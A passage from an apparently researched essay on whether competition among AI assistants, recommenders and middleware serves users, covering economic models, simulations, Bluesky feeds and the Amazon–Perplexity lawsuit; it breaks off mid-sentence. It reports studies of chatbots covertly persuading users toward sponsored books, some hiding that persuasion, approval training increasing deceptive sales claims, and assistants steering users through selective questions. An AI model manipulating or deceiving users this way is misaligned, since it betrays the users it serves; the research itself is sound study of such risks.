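A provider that cared only about her decisions would tell her the truth, because its payoff would rise from 0.6 to 1. A provider that lost money when she stayed up, such as a health insurer, might have even more reason to tell her. One such provider is enough to protect her in the example, if she can recognize it. Krishna and Morgan (2001), in *A Model Of Expertise*, prove a similar result for a decision maker who can consult two experts in turn. Consulting both never helps if they are biased in the same direction, and always helps if they are biased in opposite directions.

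Collina and colleagues suggest that the condition could also come about without opposing interests. If every company tries to build an aligned system and misses in a random direction, the misses tend to average out. But this could take many companies. With 10 possible actions and 100 possible sets of facts, by their formula, it would take about 530 systems to be 95% sure that the mismatch is no more than 0.1.

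The systems' deviations from what the user wants also have to be independent and average out to zero, which is doubtful for language models that share many of their errors. Training on audience approval can also add a common bias that averaging would not remove. El and Zou, for example, found that such training increased deceptive claims in both of their models' sales pitches.

### Whether advertising puts assistants in this position

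In the staying-up example, every provider gains when the user stays up, whichever assistant she is using. This fits the theorem about testing every system and choosing one, in which the providers she rejects still gain or lose from what she does. A drug maker, for instance, profits from a prescription for its drug even if a rival's system recommended it.

An assistant funded by advertising usually earns money only from its own users, which changes the result. Suppose the user picks a single assistant, and a provider gets the extra 2 only if she stays up using its assistant. While every assistant keeps quiet, a provider she hasn't picked gets 0.6. If it told her the truth, she would switch to it and its payoff would rise to 2.2. Her current provider would therefore have to be honest too to keep her.

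AI assistants that compete for more of a user's time can still protect her, as long as she chooses only one and can tell which is best. As in Ichihashi and Kim's model of addictive platforms, she loses this protection if she divides her evening among several feeds.

Companies' sources of income also affect whether they all want the same thing. According to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), ads in ChatGPT were earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year by the end of August. That is at most about a dollar a year for each of its more than one billion weekly users. By October, more than 100,000 advertisers had used ChatGPT Ads, which ran in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. The company also sells subscriptions, business products and pay-per-use access to its models.

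A subscriber who pays a flat fee costs the company more in computing the longer she talks, so a company funded by subscriptions may prefer shorter conversations than one funded by ads. The convex hull condition requires differences of this kind. But both companies probably want users to come back every day, because habitual users bring in more ad revenue and are more likely to renew. If so, competition between the companies could correct a bias toward long conversations while leaving a bias toward dependence in place.

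### Platforms that learn from their users

The providers in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* all have the same information. Real services learn from their users, so a service with more users may give better recommendations even if its algorithm is worse. *Competition, Alignment, and Equilibria in Digital Marketplaces* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Haghtalab, 2022) studies this with two platforms that want only to attract as many users as possible. Each platform chooses an algorithm, which recommends options and adjusts based on how good they turn out to be. Each user then picks one platform and stays with it.

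With only one user, competition between the two platforms gives her the best algorithm available. With many users, competition guarantees each user only what the best algorithm could do for her if it had to learn from her alone, and she may get little more.

Suppose the best algorithm makes good recommendations 60% of the time when it has data from one person, and 90% when it has data from everybody. All the users are on a platform with a mediocre algorithm, which gets 61% with everybody's data. A rival offers the best algorithm but has no users. Anyone who switched alone would get 60%, so nobody switches, although they would all get 90% if they moved together.

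Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, any level between the two extremes can be an equilibrium. The low end is a particular risk when one platform collects all the users before a rival enters the market. The risk is smaller if users care mainly about their next few recommendations, because data from other people takes time to improve recommendations.

Regulators could require the platforms to share their data, which would remove the leader's advantage. But sharing creates another problem, because somebody has to try unfamiliar options before anyone can learn from them. Suppose trying a new song lowers a listener's enjoyment by 1 unit, and what the platforms learn is worth 0.3 units to each of ten listeners. The information is worth 3 units to the group, but each listener would rather use a platform that leaves the trying to others, so both platforms experiment too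 little in order to keep their users.

Jagadeesan and colleagues analyse in detail a case with one safe option and one uncertain one. In this case, sharing data leads to a result strictly between the best and worst results with separate data. Sharing therefore helps users if the market would otherwise have ended up near 60%, and hurts them if it would have reached 90%.

A single curator that aimed at its users' wellbeing could reach 90% in this example, because it would have everybody's data and no rival could lure people away when it asked them to try something new. A monopolist without that aim could offer any service that people preferred to none. In this model, competition rules out the worst that a monopolist might do, but often achieves less than a well-meaning one could.

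### Users who want different things

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* covers the case of one user, or many users who all want the same thing. In *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) extend the argument to users with different interests and find that the result can depend on whether companies give each user a separate version of their system.

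An invented case, based on an example in their proof, shows why. Two political parties each run an assistant that has the locations of polling places. Rosa supports the first party and Tom the second. Both want to vote but don't know where to go. Each party gets 1 point if its own supporter votes and 2 points if the other party's supporter stays at home.

If each party has to give everyone the same answers, both keep quiet. Each party gets 2 by staying silent, because the other side's supporter stays at home. A party that revealed the address would get only 1, because it would help both Rosa and Tom vote.

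If the assistants can treat users differently, the first party can tell Rosa alone, which raises its payoff from 2 to 3. The second party has the same reason to tell Tom. Both parties end up with 1, less than when they kept quiet, and both users get to vote.

For this to work in general, each company's interests have to split into a separate part for each user, and each user's interests have to be a mix of the parts that concern her. Every user then gets nearly as much as she would from an aligned system that had only the information all the companies have in common. It is enough for some group of the companies to meet the condition. But a company that knows more than its rivals may not have to pass the benefit on to users, like the data-rich platform with the mediocre algorithm.

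A single system for everyone can also serve all its users well, but only under stricter conditions. Each company's interests must be a mix of the users' interests, and every user's interests must carry some weight with at least one company. The companies must also be able to reveal everything they know, or nearly everything.

Even then, the guarantee can fail when a new user arrives. If a company wants to keep that user uninformed, it may stop informing everyone. With personalized systems, a newcomer doesn't weaken the guarantee for existing users.

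Collina and colleagues checked both conditions on the OpinionQA surveys, treating demographic groups as the users and language models as the companies. Mixes of models matched the groups' opinions better than single models did, and adding more models improved the match. Among political groups, people who called themselves very conservative were the hardest to match.

The stricter condition had fitting errors 30% to 40% larger. Its guarantee also depends on how much weight the companies give each group. With only the best model, the worst-served group could lose about 14 times the error, so an error of 0.05 would allow a loss of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. With only the worst model, the multiple was above 20,000, which makes the guarantee meaningless. Adding one or two models greatly reduced these multiples.

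The results favour personalization, but they don't account for two of its risks. The model assumes that each user knows how her own version of every system behaves, which is harder to find out when no two people get the same answers. It also includes only the effects of each user's choices on that user, which leaves out any hostility that personalized feeds might create between Rosa and Tom.

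## Whether people can tell a good intermediary from a bad one

Collina and colleagues' guarantees assume that users know how each AI system behaves, or can test several and recognize the best. Competition pushes companies to improve only what users notice. If nobody can tell which of ten assistants improves people's lives, their makers will compete on price, speed and charm instead.

### What users can judge, and when

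Economists sort goods by when buyers can judge their quality. Buyers can judge a search good, such as a plain white shirt, before they pay. They can judge an experience good, such as a restaurant meal, only after they try it. They may never be able to judge a credence good, such as a car repair. The car runs again, but the buyer may not know whether the old part would have lasted another five years.

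An intermediary has features of all three kinds. People can compare two assistants' prices before signing up, and they learn within a week which one finds the right documents. Some effects on wellbeing are easy to notice, such as going to bed at 2 a.m., but most are closer to the car repair. Someone who feels lonelier after a year with an assistant can't know how the year would have gone with another one, and never sees the articles and invitations their assistant left out. Rare harms are even harder to spot. If an assistant seriously harms one user in 10,000 each year, a person who tries it for a year has a 99.99% chance of escaping that harm and thinking it is safe.

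People can also fail to notice that they are being steered. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to use either a search engine or a chatbot to choose a book to receive. The researchers randomly chose a fifth of the books to be "sponsored" and promoted them in different ways.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Participants who chose one | Accuracy in spotting them |
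|---|---|---|
| Search engine lists them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot shows them first, in neutral language | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tries to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tries to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tries to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Participants named the books they thought were promoted, and the last column gives the average share of those books that really were. Anyone who noticed no promotion counts as zero. Persuasion was slightly lower with labels, but the difference was not statistically significant.

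Satisfaction scores would not have revealed the steering, because chatbot users were happier with the experience than search users. People the chatbot had persuaded were also about as likely as others to keep their book when offered $1 instead. The experiment doesn't show that they got worse books, since the sponsored books were chosen at random. But some of them minded the sponsorship, since the share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points when they learned about it.

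Users can protect themselves more easily when the relevant facts are simple to check. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that a short request for a table countered sponsored recommendations in twelve language models. Users can compare air fares this way, but nobody can yet do the same for effects on wellbeing.

### A model of platforms that exaggerate

A personal agent could help by remembering which services have misled its user. Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation*, published a model in November that shows how much this helps. In each round, the user wants something, and several platform agents each offer one item. The item has a true value *r* between 0 and 1, which the user discovers only by consuming it. The platform reports

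reported value = r + λ(1 − r)

where λ is how much it exaggerates. At λ = 0 the report is honest, and at λ = 1 the platform calls every item perfect.

The user agent subtracts a correction from each platform's report and tends to choose the item with the highest result, though with some randomness. All corrections start at zero. After the user consumes an item, the agent updates the correction for the platform that supplied it:

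new correction = old correction + η × (reported value − true value − old correction)

Suppose a platform offers an item worth 0.4 with λ = 0.5, so it reports a value of 0.7. With full updating (η = 1), the agent subtracts 0.3 from that platform's next report. The agent learns nothing about the platforms it didn't choose.

Suppose the agent has no such memory and takes every report at face value. If all platforms claim the maximum of 1, none can gain by changing, because the agent would choose a platform less often if it claimed less. So all platforms exaggerating is an equilibrium, even though platforms in this model earn more when the items users choose from them are good.

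The reports then contain no information, so the agent chooses at random and the user can expect only the average value of the items on offer. With five items worth 0.9, 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3, that average is 0.5. A user who stayed with the platform offering the best item would have got 0.9. Zheng and colleagues prove that platforms would have no reason to leave this equilibrium, but not that they will end up in it.

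### How much experience the agent needs

With credibility checks, the model guarantees that

U − B ≥ G − nΨ/T − δ/(2ν)

The terms are:

- *U* is the average value the user gets through the agent, and *B* is the average from staying with the original platform.
- *G* is how much the user would gain over the original platform if the agent could see every item's true value.
- *n* is the number of platforms, and *T* is the number of items the user has consumed.
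- Ψ is the cost of checking one platform's credibility. It is at most 1 with full updating, and higher if the agent updates slowly.
- δ is the most that the gap between any platform's claims and reality varies over time.
- ν is the amount of randomness in the agent's choices.

Suppose there are 20 platforms, choosing accurately among them would gain the user 0.1, each platform's exaggeration is stable (δ = 0), and the agent updates fully. The loss from checking is then at most 20/*T* after *T* items, which falls to 0.1 at 200 items. From then on, the user is guaranteed to do at least as well on average as on the original platform. Someone who consumes ten items a day reaches that point in 20 days.

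Effects on wellbeing take longer to appear. Suppose, going beyond the model, that a user could tell how a choice had affected their wellbeing only once a month. Collecting 200 observations would take almost 17 years. Even that is optimistic, because feedback in the model is exact, whereas a bad month may have nothing to do with the assistant. An agent with noisy feedback would have to update more slowly. At the rate Zheng and colleagues used in most of their simulations (η = 0.2, with ν = 0.1), the guarantee would require about 2,700 observations, or more than 220 years of monthly feedback.

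The guarantee also weakens quickly if platforms change their behaviour. With full updating and ν = 0.1, the number of items required doubles from 200 to 400 if the gap between claims and reality varies by 0.01. If the gap varies by 0.02, no amount of experience is enough. A company that releases a new model every few months could easily change by more than that before its users had learned much about the old one.

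But users may benefit long before the guarantee applies. In one simulated market, the formula required 1,465 items, but users were already better off than on their original platform after 128. The same ratio would cut the 17 years to about a year and a half, though there is no evidence that the ratio would hold for wellbeing.

Checking many platforms can leave the user worse off at first. Suppose the original platform always offers items worth 0.5, a new one offers items worth 1, and 18 others offer worthless items, but all 20 claim that their items have the maximum value. Over the first ten items, the user gets an average of at most 0.11. Even after finding the best platform, the agent keeps trying others whose claims it hasn't yet disproved. A better-designed agent might stop looking sooner.

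### What happened in simulated markets

Zheng and colleagues also simulated markets with 16 platforms that learned from experience how much to exaggerate. Each user consumed 4,096 items. The middle columns show the average change in value compared with staying on the original platform.

| Market | Agent believes all claims | Agent checks credibility | Users still worse off with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
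| Invented items | −0.039 | +0.048 | 33% |
| Amazon musical instruments | −0.014 | −0.008 | 67% |

Credibility checks helped in both markets, but users in the Amazon market still ended up 0.008 below their original level on average. The range of plausible values just includes zero, so the loss may not be real. Even an agent that knew every item's true value would have left users slightly worse off, so exaggeration wasn't the main cause. The best products were only a little better than what the original platform offered, and the randomness in the agent's choices harmed users more than the wider selection helped them.

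The result also depended on how the researchers measured value. They first used a product's similarity to the user's request. When they used predicted star ratings instead, users got 0.009 more value than from their original platform. Neither measure is clearly right. Similarity had a weak or even negative relationship with real customers' ratings, and the predicted ratings were no more accurate than a much simpler forecast.

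Much the same team had published a more detailed simulation in July, *The User Asks, Platforms Compete* (Hong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), in which language models played the users, their agents and the platforms. They based each shopping request on a real Amazon customer's history and treated one product the customer had bought and rated highly as the wanted item. Each platform offered one product, the agent shortlisted three, and the user bought one or nothing.

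Increasing the number of platforms from 6 to 24 made it 8 percentage points more likely that at least one would offer the wanted item. But the agent shortlisted that item 13.6 points less often, and users bought it 13 points less often. Offers of the wanted item more than doubled, but competing offers grew faster. Lengthening the shortlist from one place to six made the wanted item 38 points more likely to appear on it, mostly in the lower places, but only about 2 points more likely to be bought.

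A user who bought something other than the wanted item may have been just as happy with it. The larger market also divided the same products differently among platforms. The results don't support having a single platform either. Users whose agents searched six platforms bought the wanted item more than four times as often as users who entered one platform at random, although much of that advantage came from how the simulation was designed.

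In the six-platform market, a third of the platforms described their products in confident, one-sided language, and they won 73% to 78% of the top places on the shortlists. When agents recorded how each platform's claims compared with the user's later reviews, that share fell to between 36% and 41%, and purchases of the wanted item rose by about 6 points. The platforms never changed their style, which made them easier to learn about than real companies would be.

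An agent can also fail its user through its own mistakes. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built by researchers at Microsoft, in which assistants order meals from restaurants' agents. Some assistants came close to the best possible result when a search tool gave them the three best matches. With an ordinary search tool, showing them 100 results instead of 3 reduced customers' total benefit by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (set to reason very little) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most assistants contacted only a few restaurants, no matter how many they saw.

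The assistants also chose the first offer to arrive 60% to 100% of the time and almost never chose the third, which gave the fastest restaurant a 10- to 30-fold advantage. A restaurant would then gain more from replying quickly than from cooking well or charging less. A customer who receives a decent meal wouldn't know that a cheaper offer had arrived a moment later. The numbers probably don't describe current agents, because the models are now old and the assistants couldn't learn from earlier orders, but they do show a kind of failure that customers would struggle to detect.

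### Sharing what users learn

Each agent in Zheng and colleagues' model learns only from its own user, so having more users doesn't speed up the checking. If 200 people pooled their monthly observations, they could collect in one month what would take one person almost 17 years. But that holds only if the platforms treat them all alike, which personalized services may not do.

Hong and colleagues tested pooling users' records in their simulated market. Over the first 50 rounds, exaggerating platforms won 39% of top places when all users shared one record, 57% when each user's agent kept its own, and 73% without records. After 200 rounds, pooling made almost no difference, and over the whole run it didn't increase purchases of the item users wanted. But these users got feedback after every purchase. Pooling should matter more for wellbeing, where one person's experience accumulates too slowly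 to help much.

The details people share also matter. *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets* (Lucier, Immorlica and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of agents that question caterers for customers. If an agent reports only that a caterer was unsuitable, later customers can't tell whether the caterer was busy that day or couldn't meet a guest's dietary needs. Customers may then give up on a good caterer too early, and more thorough questioning can make them worse off in the long run. Reporting the result of each check avoids this in one version of the model. Detailed reports about wellbeing, though, would include people's moods, sleep and relationships, which many would rather keep private.

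Even many honest reports can mislead, because people choose their own intermediaries. If anxious people prefer a gentler assistant, its users will report more anxiety than other people, even if the assistant helps them.

### Audits, liability and published trials

Independent auditors can run tests that users can't. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured how easily sellers can influence AI shoppers. They added a sentence such as "Recommended by audio experts" to one of two otherwise matched products, then raised that product's price until the AI recommended it only half the time. At equal prices, six of the sentences they tested each led the AI to choose the product at least 95% of the time, so they looked equally powerful. The price test showed that they were worth from 1.6% to 21.4% of the price, or about $3 to $43 on a $200 pair of headphones.

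An audit that checks only the final ranking can miss steering in the questions an assistant asks beforehand. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes an assistant that asks about the features where a sponsored product does best. It might ask how much battery life someone needs but never mention weight, then rank the products faithfully by the answers.

*Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) shows with a model that accurate rankings can also lead to worse purchases. Suppose a shop sells a laptop worth $1,000 to a buyer for $600, and a basic one worth $400 for $300. The buyer chooses the better laptop and gains $400. An AI assistant then finds a mid-range laptop elsewhere, worth $700 and priced at $320, and competition lowers the price of the best one to $550. The assistant correctly ranks the best laptop first, since it would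 now gain the buyer $450. But when the buyer compares it with the mid-range one, the difference in price stands out more than the difference in quality. The buyer chooses the mid-range laptop and gains $380, which is $20 less than before the assistant arrived. In the model, such losses can occur even when consumers as a group gain, so an auditor has to look at what people end up with.

Another approach is to make companies promise loyalty and hold them to it. Greenwood (2026), in *Loyal Agent Evals*, developed tests of whether AI agents keep such promises. The tests were made for a Stanford project with the consumer organization Consumer Reports. Loyal Agents' *Observable Contractual Loyalty* (2026) reports that none of the consumer terms it surveyed for leading AI models expressly commits the provider to a duty of loyalty.

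Legal liability can work even when customers can't judge quality. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) describes it as the one institution that reliably sustains markets for credence goods, though courts enforce it imperfectly. A company that expects to pay damages for bad advice has a reason to avoid giving it. But someone has to prove that the advice caused the harm, which may require a controlled trial when the harm is a gradual change in wellbeing.

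In such a trial, researchers would randomly assign people to different intermediaries, measure their wellbeing and publish the results whether or not the companies liked them. Detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations takes about 6,300 people per group, so comparing 20 intermediaries would take about 126,000 people. Outsiders can run large trials, as Stray and colleagues did on social media. But their trial lasted six months, and in that time an AI company may replace the model being tested. Published trials may therefore be better at exposing an unusually harmful intermediary than at picking the best of several decent ones.

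### Whether a single curator would be easier to assess

Auditors could concentrate on a single curator instead of dividing their effort among 20. Its operator could also run trials with a million people in each of two groups, enough to detect a difference in wellbeing of about 0.004 standard deviations. A harm that affects one person in 10,000 would produce about 100 cases per million people, enough to notice if somebody was looking for it. But the advantage in trial size may be small in practice, because a company with a twentieth of the market could still have millions of users.

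A single curator's trials can compare only the versions its operator chooses to build. If every version encourages people to depend on it, they may all score the same, and the curator will look harmless. The operator also holds the data and has an interest in publishing the flattering results, so outsiders would need a legal right to see everything and choose some of the tests.

Any version of a universal curator is also hard to judge because people can affect one another, a problem that weakened Facebook's test of its 2018 ranking. It would be better to compare entire towns or countries that use different curators. With competing curators, such differences may arise without anyone planning them, though the places would differ in other ways too. Under a single curator, a government would have to exempt some places deliberately and make sure they had a good alternative, since comparing the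 curator with a neglected substitute would reveal little.

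## Separating the curator from the platform, and setting common rules

On most platforms today, one company stores people's posts, decides which ones each user sees and sells the ads. Splitting these jobs would let people change curators without losing touch with their friends there. It would also make curators easier for researchers to compare, because several could rank the same posts. Governments could instead leave the companies as they are and make them all follow common rules. Both approaches fall between a single curator for everybody and unregulated competition.

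### How middleware works

Middleware lets outsiders rank or filter a platform's posts. A civil rights group could offer one version of a feed, a news organization could add fact-checks, and someone else could make a version for families. Zhou, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice*, study the first large working example, on the social network Bluesky, which has more than 45 million users and opened its feeds to outsiders in 2023. It works roughly like this:

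1. Bluesky's servers store posts, follows and likes, which outsiders can read through an open protocol, a public set of rules for exchanging data.
2. A feed creator writes a rule for choosing posts and runs it on their own server or through a feed-building tool.
3. A user finds the feed in the app and adds it.
4. Each time the user opens the feed, the app asks the creator's server what to show. The server sends back a list of posts, and the app displays them.
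5. The creator can see likes and replies, which are public. Bluesky also records clicks and views, and has begun to share such data with feed developers.

This process includes no payment to the creator, who could charge users a fee, accept donations, receive a share of the platform's revenue, or put ads in the feed. A creator who depends on ads has the same reason as a platform to keep people scrolling, so moving the ranking to middleware may not change its purpose.

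Separating the curator from the platform still leaves the platform with a good deal of power. In 2024, Bluesky's own servers still held 98.9% of users' data. Supporters of middleware hope that having many curators will make it harder for governments to suppress speech, which would fit Besley and Prat's model of media bribery. But a government that can make the host delete a post doesn't have to persuade any curators to hide it.

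### Adding a second recommender

Buhayh, McKinnie and Burke (2025), in *Decoupled Recommender Systems*, built a simulation called SMORES to see who gains when users can choose their recommender. They took 600 viewers from a set of real film ratings and exaggerated their tastes, so that 10% of them strongly preferred Westerns and the rest mostly avoided them. Nine film studios offered 100 assorted films each, and a tenth studio offered only Westerns. Every day, each viewer received five recommendations and watched one film. Every 30 days, viewers who were getting poor matches could switch recommenders.

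In a simulation where viewers had to watch something every day, a single general recommender gave fans of Westerns much worse matches than it gave everyone else. Adding a second recommender that offered only Westerns helped them a great deal and left other viewers slightly worse off. The general studios lost business, partly because fans of Westerns no longer had to watch films they didn't want.

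In *Fairness for niche users and providers*, McKinnie and Canel (2025) let viewers turn down all the recommendations and counted only the films they chose. This time the minority was horror fans, about 1.5% of viewers. Their average match score was 0.25 with one recommender and between 0.50 and 0.53 with two. Other viewers' scores barely changed, and the general studios lost very little or gained.

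These results support the worry that a single curator may serve minority tastes badly. But they compare one algorithm with two, and a single owner could run two. The argument for separate owners is that someone who loves horror may build a good horror recommender when a large company wouldn't bother.

### Taking a viewing history along

A user who switches curators leaves behind a record of what they have watched and clicked. The new curator may or may not receive this history, and the old one may keep or delete it, giving four possible regimes. *Multistakeholder Impacts of Profile Portability in a Recommender Ecosystem* (Buhayh, Canel and colleagues, 2026) simulated all four using data on films, books and video games, with three common ranking methods for each. The minority groups were fans of romance films, fantasy and paranormal books, and platform games, in which players run and jump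 through obstacles.

The last two columns show the median change in how well recommendations matched users' tastes, compared with having one recommender. Each median covers nine combinations of data and ranking method.

| Regime | New curator gets the history | Old curator keeps it | Minority-taste users | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm-specific | No | Yes | +12.1% | −0.7% |
| Cold start | No | No | +15.2% | −3.9% |
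| User ownership | Yes | No | +7.5% | −1.4% |
| Universal profile | Yes | Yes | +7.1% | −2.1% |

Minority-taste users gained in 35 of the 36 cases. Their gains were generally larger when they couldn't bring their history along, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. This is probably because people with mainstream tastes also tried the specialist recommender, and their histories added data that was useless for its core audience. A real specialist could ignore such data, so the result isn't a good argument against letting people take their history with them. It does suggest that middleware can be useful before platforms agree to share histories.

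The gains were largest where the general recommender had served the minority worst. With one ranking method, the second recommender gave fans of platform games matches 192% better than before. But these fans made up only 2% of players, and matches for the other 98% got 3.4% worse, so the overall average fell by about 1%. In another case, matches for the other players got 26% worse, nearly as large a change in percentage terms as the fans' gain.

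Results for creators were more erratic. Those who catered to the minority gained in 23 of the 36 cases, with changes ranging from a 63% loss to a 357% gain. Other creators lost in all but two cases. No regime was consistently best for either group.

The simulations leave out much of what makes curation risky. The researchers designed the only two recommenders in advance, and neither has to make money. Users' tastes never change, so a curator can't create a craving or help someone get over one. The score only measures how well items match a user's favourite genres, so a compulsive gambler who received betting videos all night would count as well served. Simulated users also switch whenever their matches are poor enough and the other recommender looks better, whereas most real users keep the default.

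European law already provides parts of these regimes. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to take their data to another service, but using that right doesn't automatically make the old service delete its copy. Someone who wanted the "user ownership" regime would have to request deletion separately. California law gives people similar rights. Companies have also built tools for direct transfers between services, though few people or platforms use them so far.

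### What happened on Bluesky

Bluesky shows how middleware works in practice. Zhou and colleagues collected data on 88,302 custom feeds in January 2026 and interviewed 24 people who run feeds and two who build feed-making tools. Some creators wanted to deliver content, such as news from vetted organizations. Others wanted to bring people together, and they welcomed newcomers, removed spam and settled arguments. One compared the job to a librarian's, making sure that "people aren't yelling" and that books go back on the shelf.

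Most Bluesky feeds have almost no audience. Bluesky doesn't reveal who reads a feed, so the researchers counted the people who had liked it. About 49,000 feeds had at least one like. Among those, the median was three likes, and only 121 feeds had more than 1,000. A feed about a rare hobby may suit its few readers perfectly, but a small audience makes it hard to cover any costs.

The creators are mostly unpaid. One who runs a news feed that is among the largest estimated that ads had brought in $2,000 to $3,000 over the past year, and gave about half to related software projects. A developer whose tool hosts thousands of feeds relied on about 150 sponsors and once received $1,000 from Bluesky. Donations covered most of the server costs until traffic grew around the US elections.

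Although anyone can make a feed, most creators depend on a few tools. Of the 24 creators interviewed, 21 used one of these tools or had moved to one. In 2024, one tool, SkyFeed, hosted 85% of all custom feeds. If it had failed or its owner had misused it, tens of thousands of apparently separate curators could have been affected at once.

Creators also struggle to learn what readers want. Most feeds collect posts containing certain keywords, and readers rarely send comments. Bluesky's own Discover feed has long been able to learn from clicks and views that outside creators couldn't see. One creator said the newly shared data finally made "real recommendation work" possible. But giving independent curators enough data to compete also lets more outsiders see what people read. One tool developer disliked the idea of several organizations knowing what a reader does and worried about personalized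 ads.

Bluesky also controls how people discover feeds. One creator complained that new users see the same top feeds as two years ago, all in English and often about the United States. Another had sent thousands of messages telling people that custom feeds existed. A platform can therefore weaken middleware by making it hard to find, even without blocking it.

Independent curators can abuse their position too. To show how easily this could happen, one creator changed a joke feed into one about trans rights overnight while dozens of people still had it pinned. Another pointed out that a creator could secretly sell a feed to someone with a political agenda. Publishing a feed's rules would expose such changes, but spammers would also learn which keywords to use. Zhou and colleagues instead suggest showing examples of what a feed includes and leaves out.

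A personalized feed called For You became the most liked custom feed on Bluesky as the study was ending. The study interprets this as a sign that even an open system tends to reproduce the kind of feed that big platforms offer. It is also evidence that an outsider can build a personalized feed that people prefer to other custom feeds. Nobody has shown that either kind of custom feed improves readers' lives, and the study didn't interview readers.

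### Agents that re-rank for one person

Middleware needs a platform that lets outsiders rank its content. A user agent could do some of the same work on the user's side by reading what a platform offers and showing the user only part of it. Kapoor and colleagues call such agents "agent advocates" and want them to run on the user's device or in a private, encrypted part of the cloud, so that the user can see and control what they do.

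Such an agent could combine feeds from several networks or start a group chat among friends who use different messaging apps. It could also decide whether each article was worth paying a few cents for, which most people wouldn't bother to do themselves. In each case, the user would have less reason to stay on one platform for convenience.

Xu, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *InstructAgent*, built an agent of this kind and tested it on lists of books, films and businesses. It works in three steps:

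1. One language model reads the user's request, such as a wish for a certain kind of story, and looks up background information if necessary.
2. Another puts the platform's list in a new order based on the request and the user's history.
3. The agent compares the new list with the original and starts again if it has invented or lost an item.

A fuller version also builds a profile of the user from their past choices and reviews. It learns only from that user, so the habits of more active users can't outweigh those of someone who rarely uses the service.

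In each test, the agent received ten items, one of which the user had chosen. On Amazon books, the fuller version put that item first 35% of the time, compared with 31% for the best existing method and 10% for guessing. On films and television, it did so 46% of the time, compared with 35% for the best existing method. Across all the data and measures, it improved on the next-best method by an average of 16.6%. It helped both frequent and infrequent users.

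The researchers also inserted unwanted ads, and the agent was better than the other methods at moving them down the list. But the ads were for items from a different category, such as a film in a list of books. A sponsored book in a list of books would be much harder to recognize.

The requests were artificial too. A language model wrote them from reviews users left after choosing the item, and the researchers removed many of the requests that gave the answer away. A real person who doesn't yet know what they want may write a less helpful request. Predicting someone's next purchase also doesn't necessarily improve their life. And an agent that only reorders a list can't show anything the platform left out.

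Kapoor and colleagues argue that relying on OpenAI or Google for an agent's underlying model is too fragile, since either company could change its terms. They want governments to support public models that anyone can use and affordable computing power to run them, because the best models are too large for most people's devices. Users would also need evidence that an agent is loyal, which could come from credentials that identify who is responsible for the agent and certify that it has a duty to the user.

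A company that makes user agents also has to earn money, so it could start by serving users and then sell its recommendations once they depend on it, becoming the kind of platform it had promised to replace. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge this risk and concede that earlier attempts to decentralize the internet often failed. They think agents have a better chance because agents can work with existing platforms, so users don't have to persuade their friends to move.

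### Whether platforms can keep agents out

That advantage depends on platforms giving the agents access. The main legal test so far concerns shopping. Perplexity, an AI company, makes Comet, a web browser with an assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon told Perplexity to stop and then sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), Perplexity replied that Amazon was trying to suppress a rival product that threatened its advertising and upselling.

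In March 2026, a judge ordered Perplexity to keep its agents off Amazon. She relied on Facebook's earlier win against Power Ventures, a company that gathered people's social media accounts in one place. An appeals court suspended her order while it considered the case, then threw the order out on August 4. It was the first federal appeals court to consider how the hacking law applies to AI agents, according to WSGR's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

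The decision depended on who was accessing Amazon's computers. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that Comet runs on the user's own computer and loads Amazon's pages like any other browser. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions on where to go next. On the evidence before the court, Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's. The judges concluded that the assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so the user was the one accessing Amazon.

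The same reasoning might protect an agent that reads a social media feed on the user's screen and hides half of it, but perhaps not one that logs in from its maker's servers while the user is asleep. The judges limited their decision to this law and these facts, and said they were not creating a new legal regime for AI agents. Perplexity could still lose on other grounds.

Amazon can also use its terms of service to regulate what customers do on its site. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomes the ruling for correcting a bad precedent. But the law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on the same page, asks whether Amazon could now pursue users. If so, people would have to check every site's rules before sending an agent there. He accepts that sites need some power to keep out hostile traffic, but expects them to claim more than they need.

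On September 10, the appeals court left its ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Later that month, Amazon filed a new version of its complaint, accusing Perplexity of telling the court something that was contradicted by data from its own servers. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon had also blocked Meta's Muse. A platform that can't use the hacking law to keep an agent out may still be able to block it with software.

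Kapoor and colleagues want regulators to forbid platforms from blocking agents on the pages people use, and perhaps to make platforms provide a direct connection for approved agents. They compare this to net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. Such a rule would need exceptions for fraud and overload, which a platform could try to use to block competitors.

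### Why a common rule can stop a race

Middleware and user agents give people more choice, but they don't remove a curator's reason to copy a rival's addictive features. A rule that binds every company can. Suppose two video apps keep adding features that hold viewers longer, with effects that mostly cancel out. Their monthly profits depend on what both of them do:

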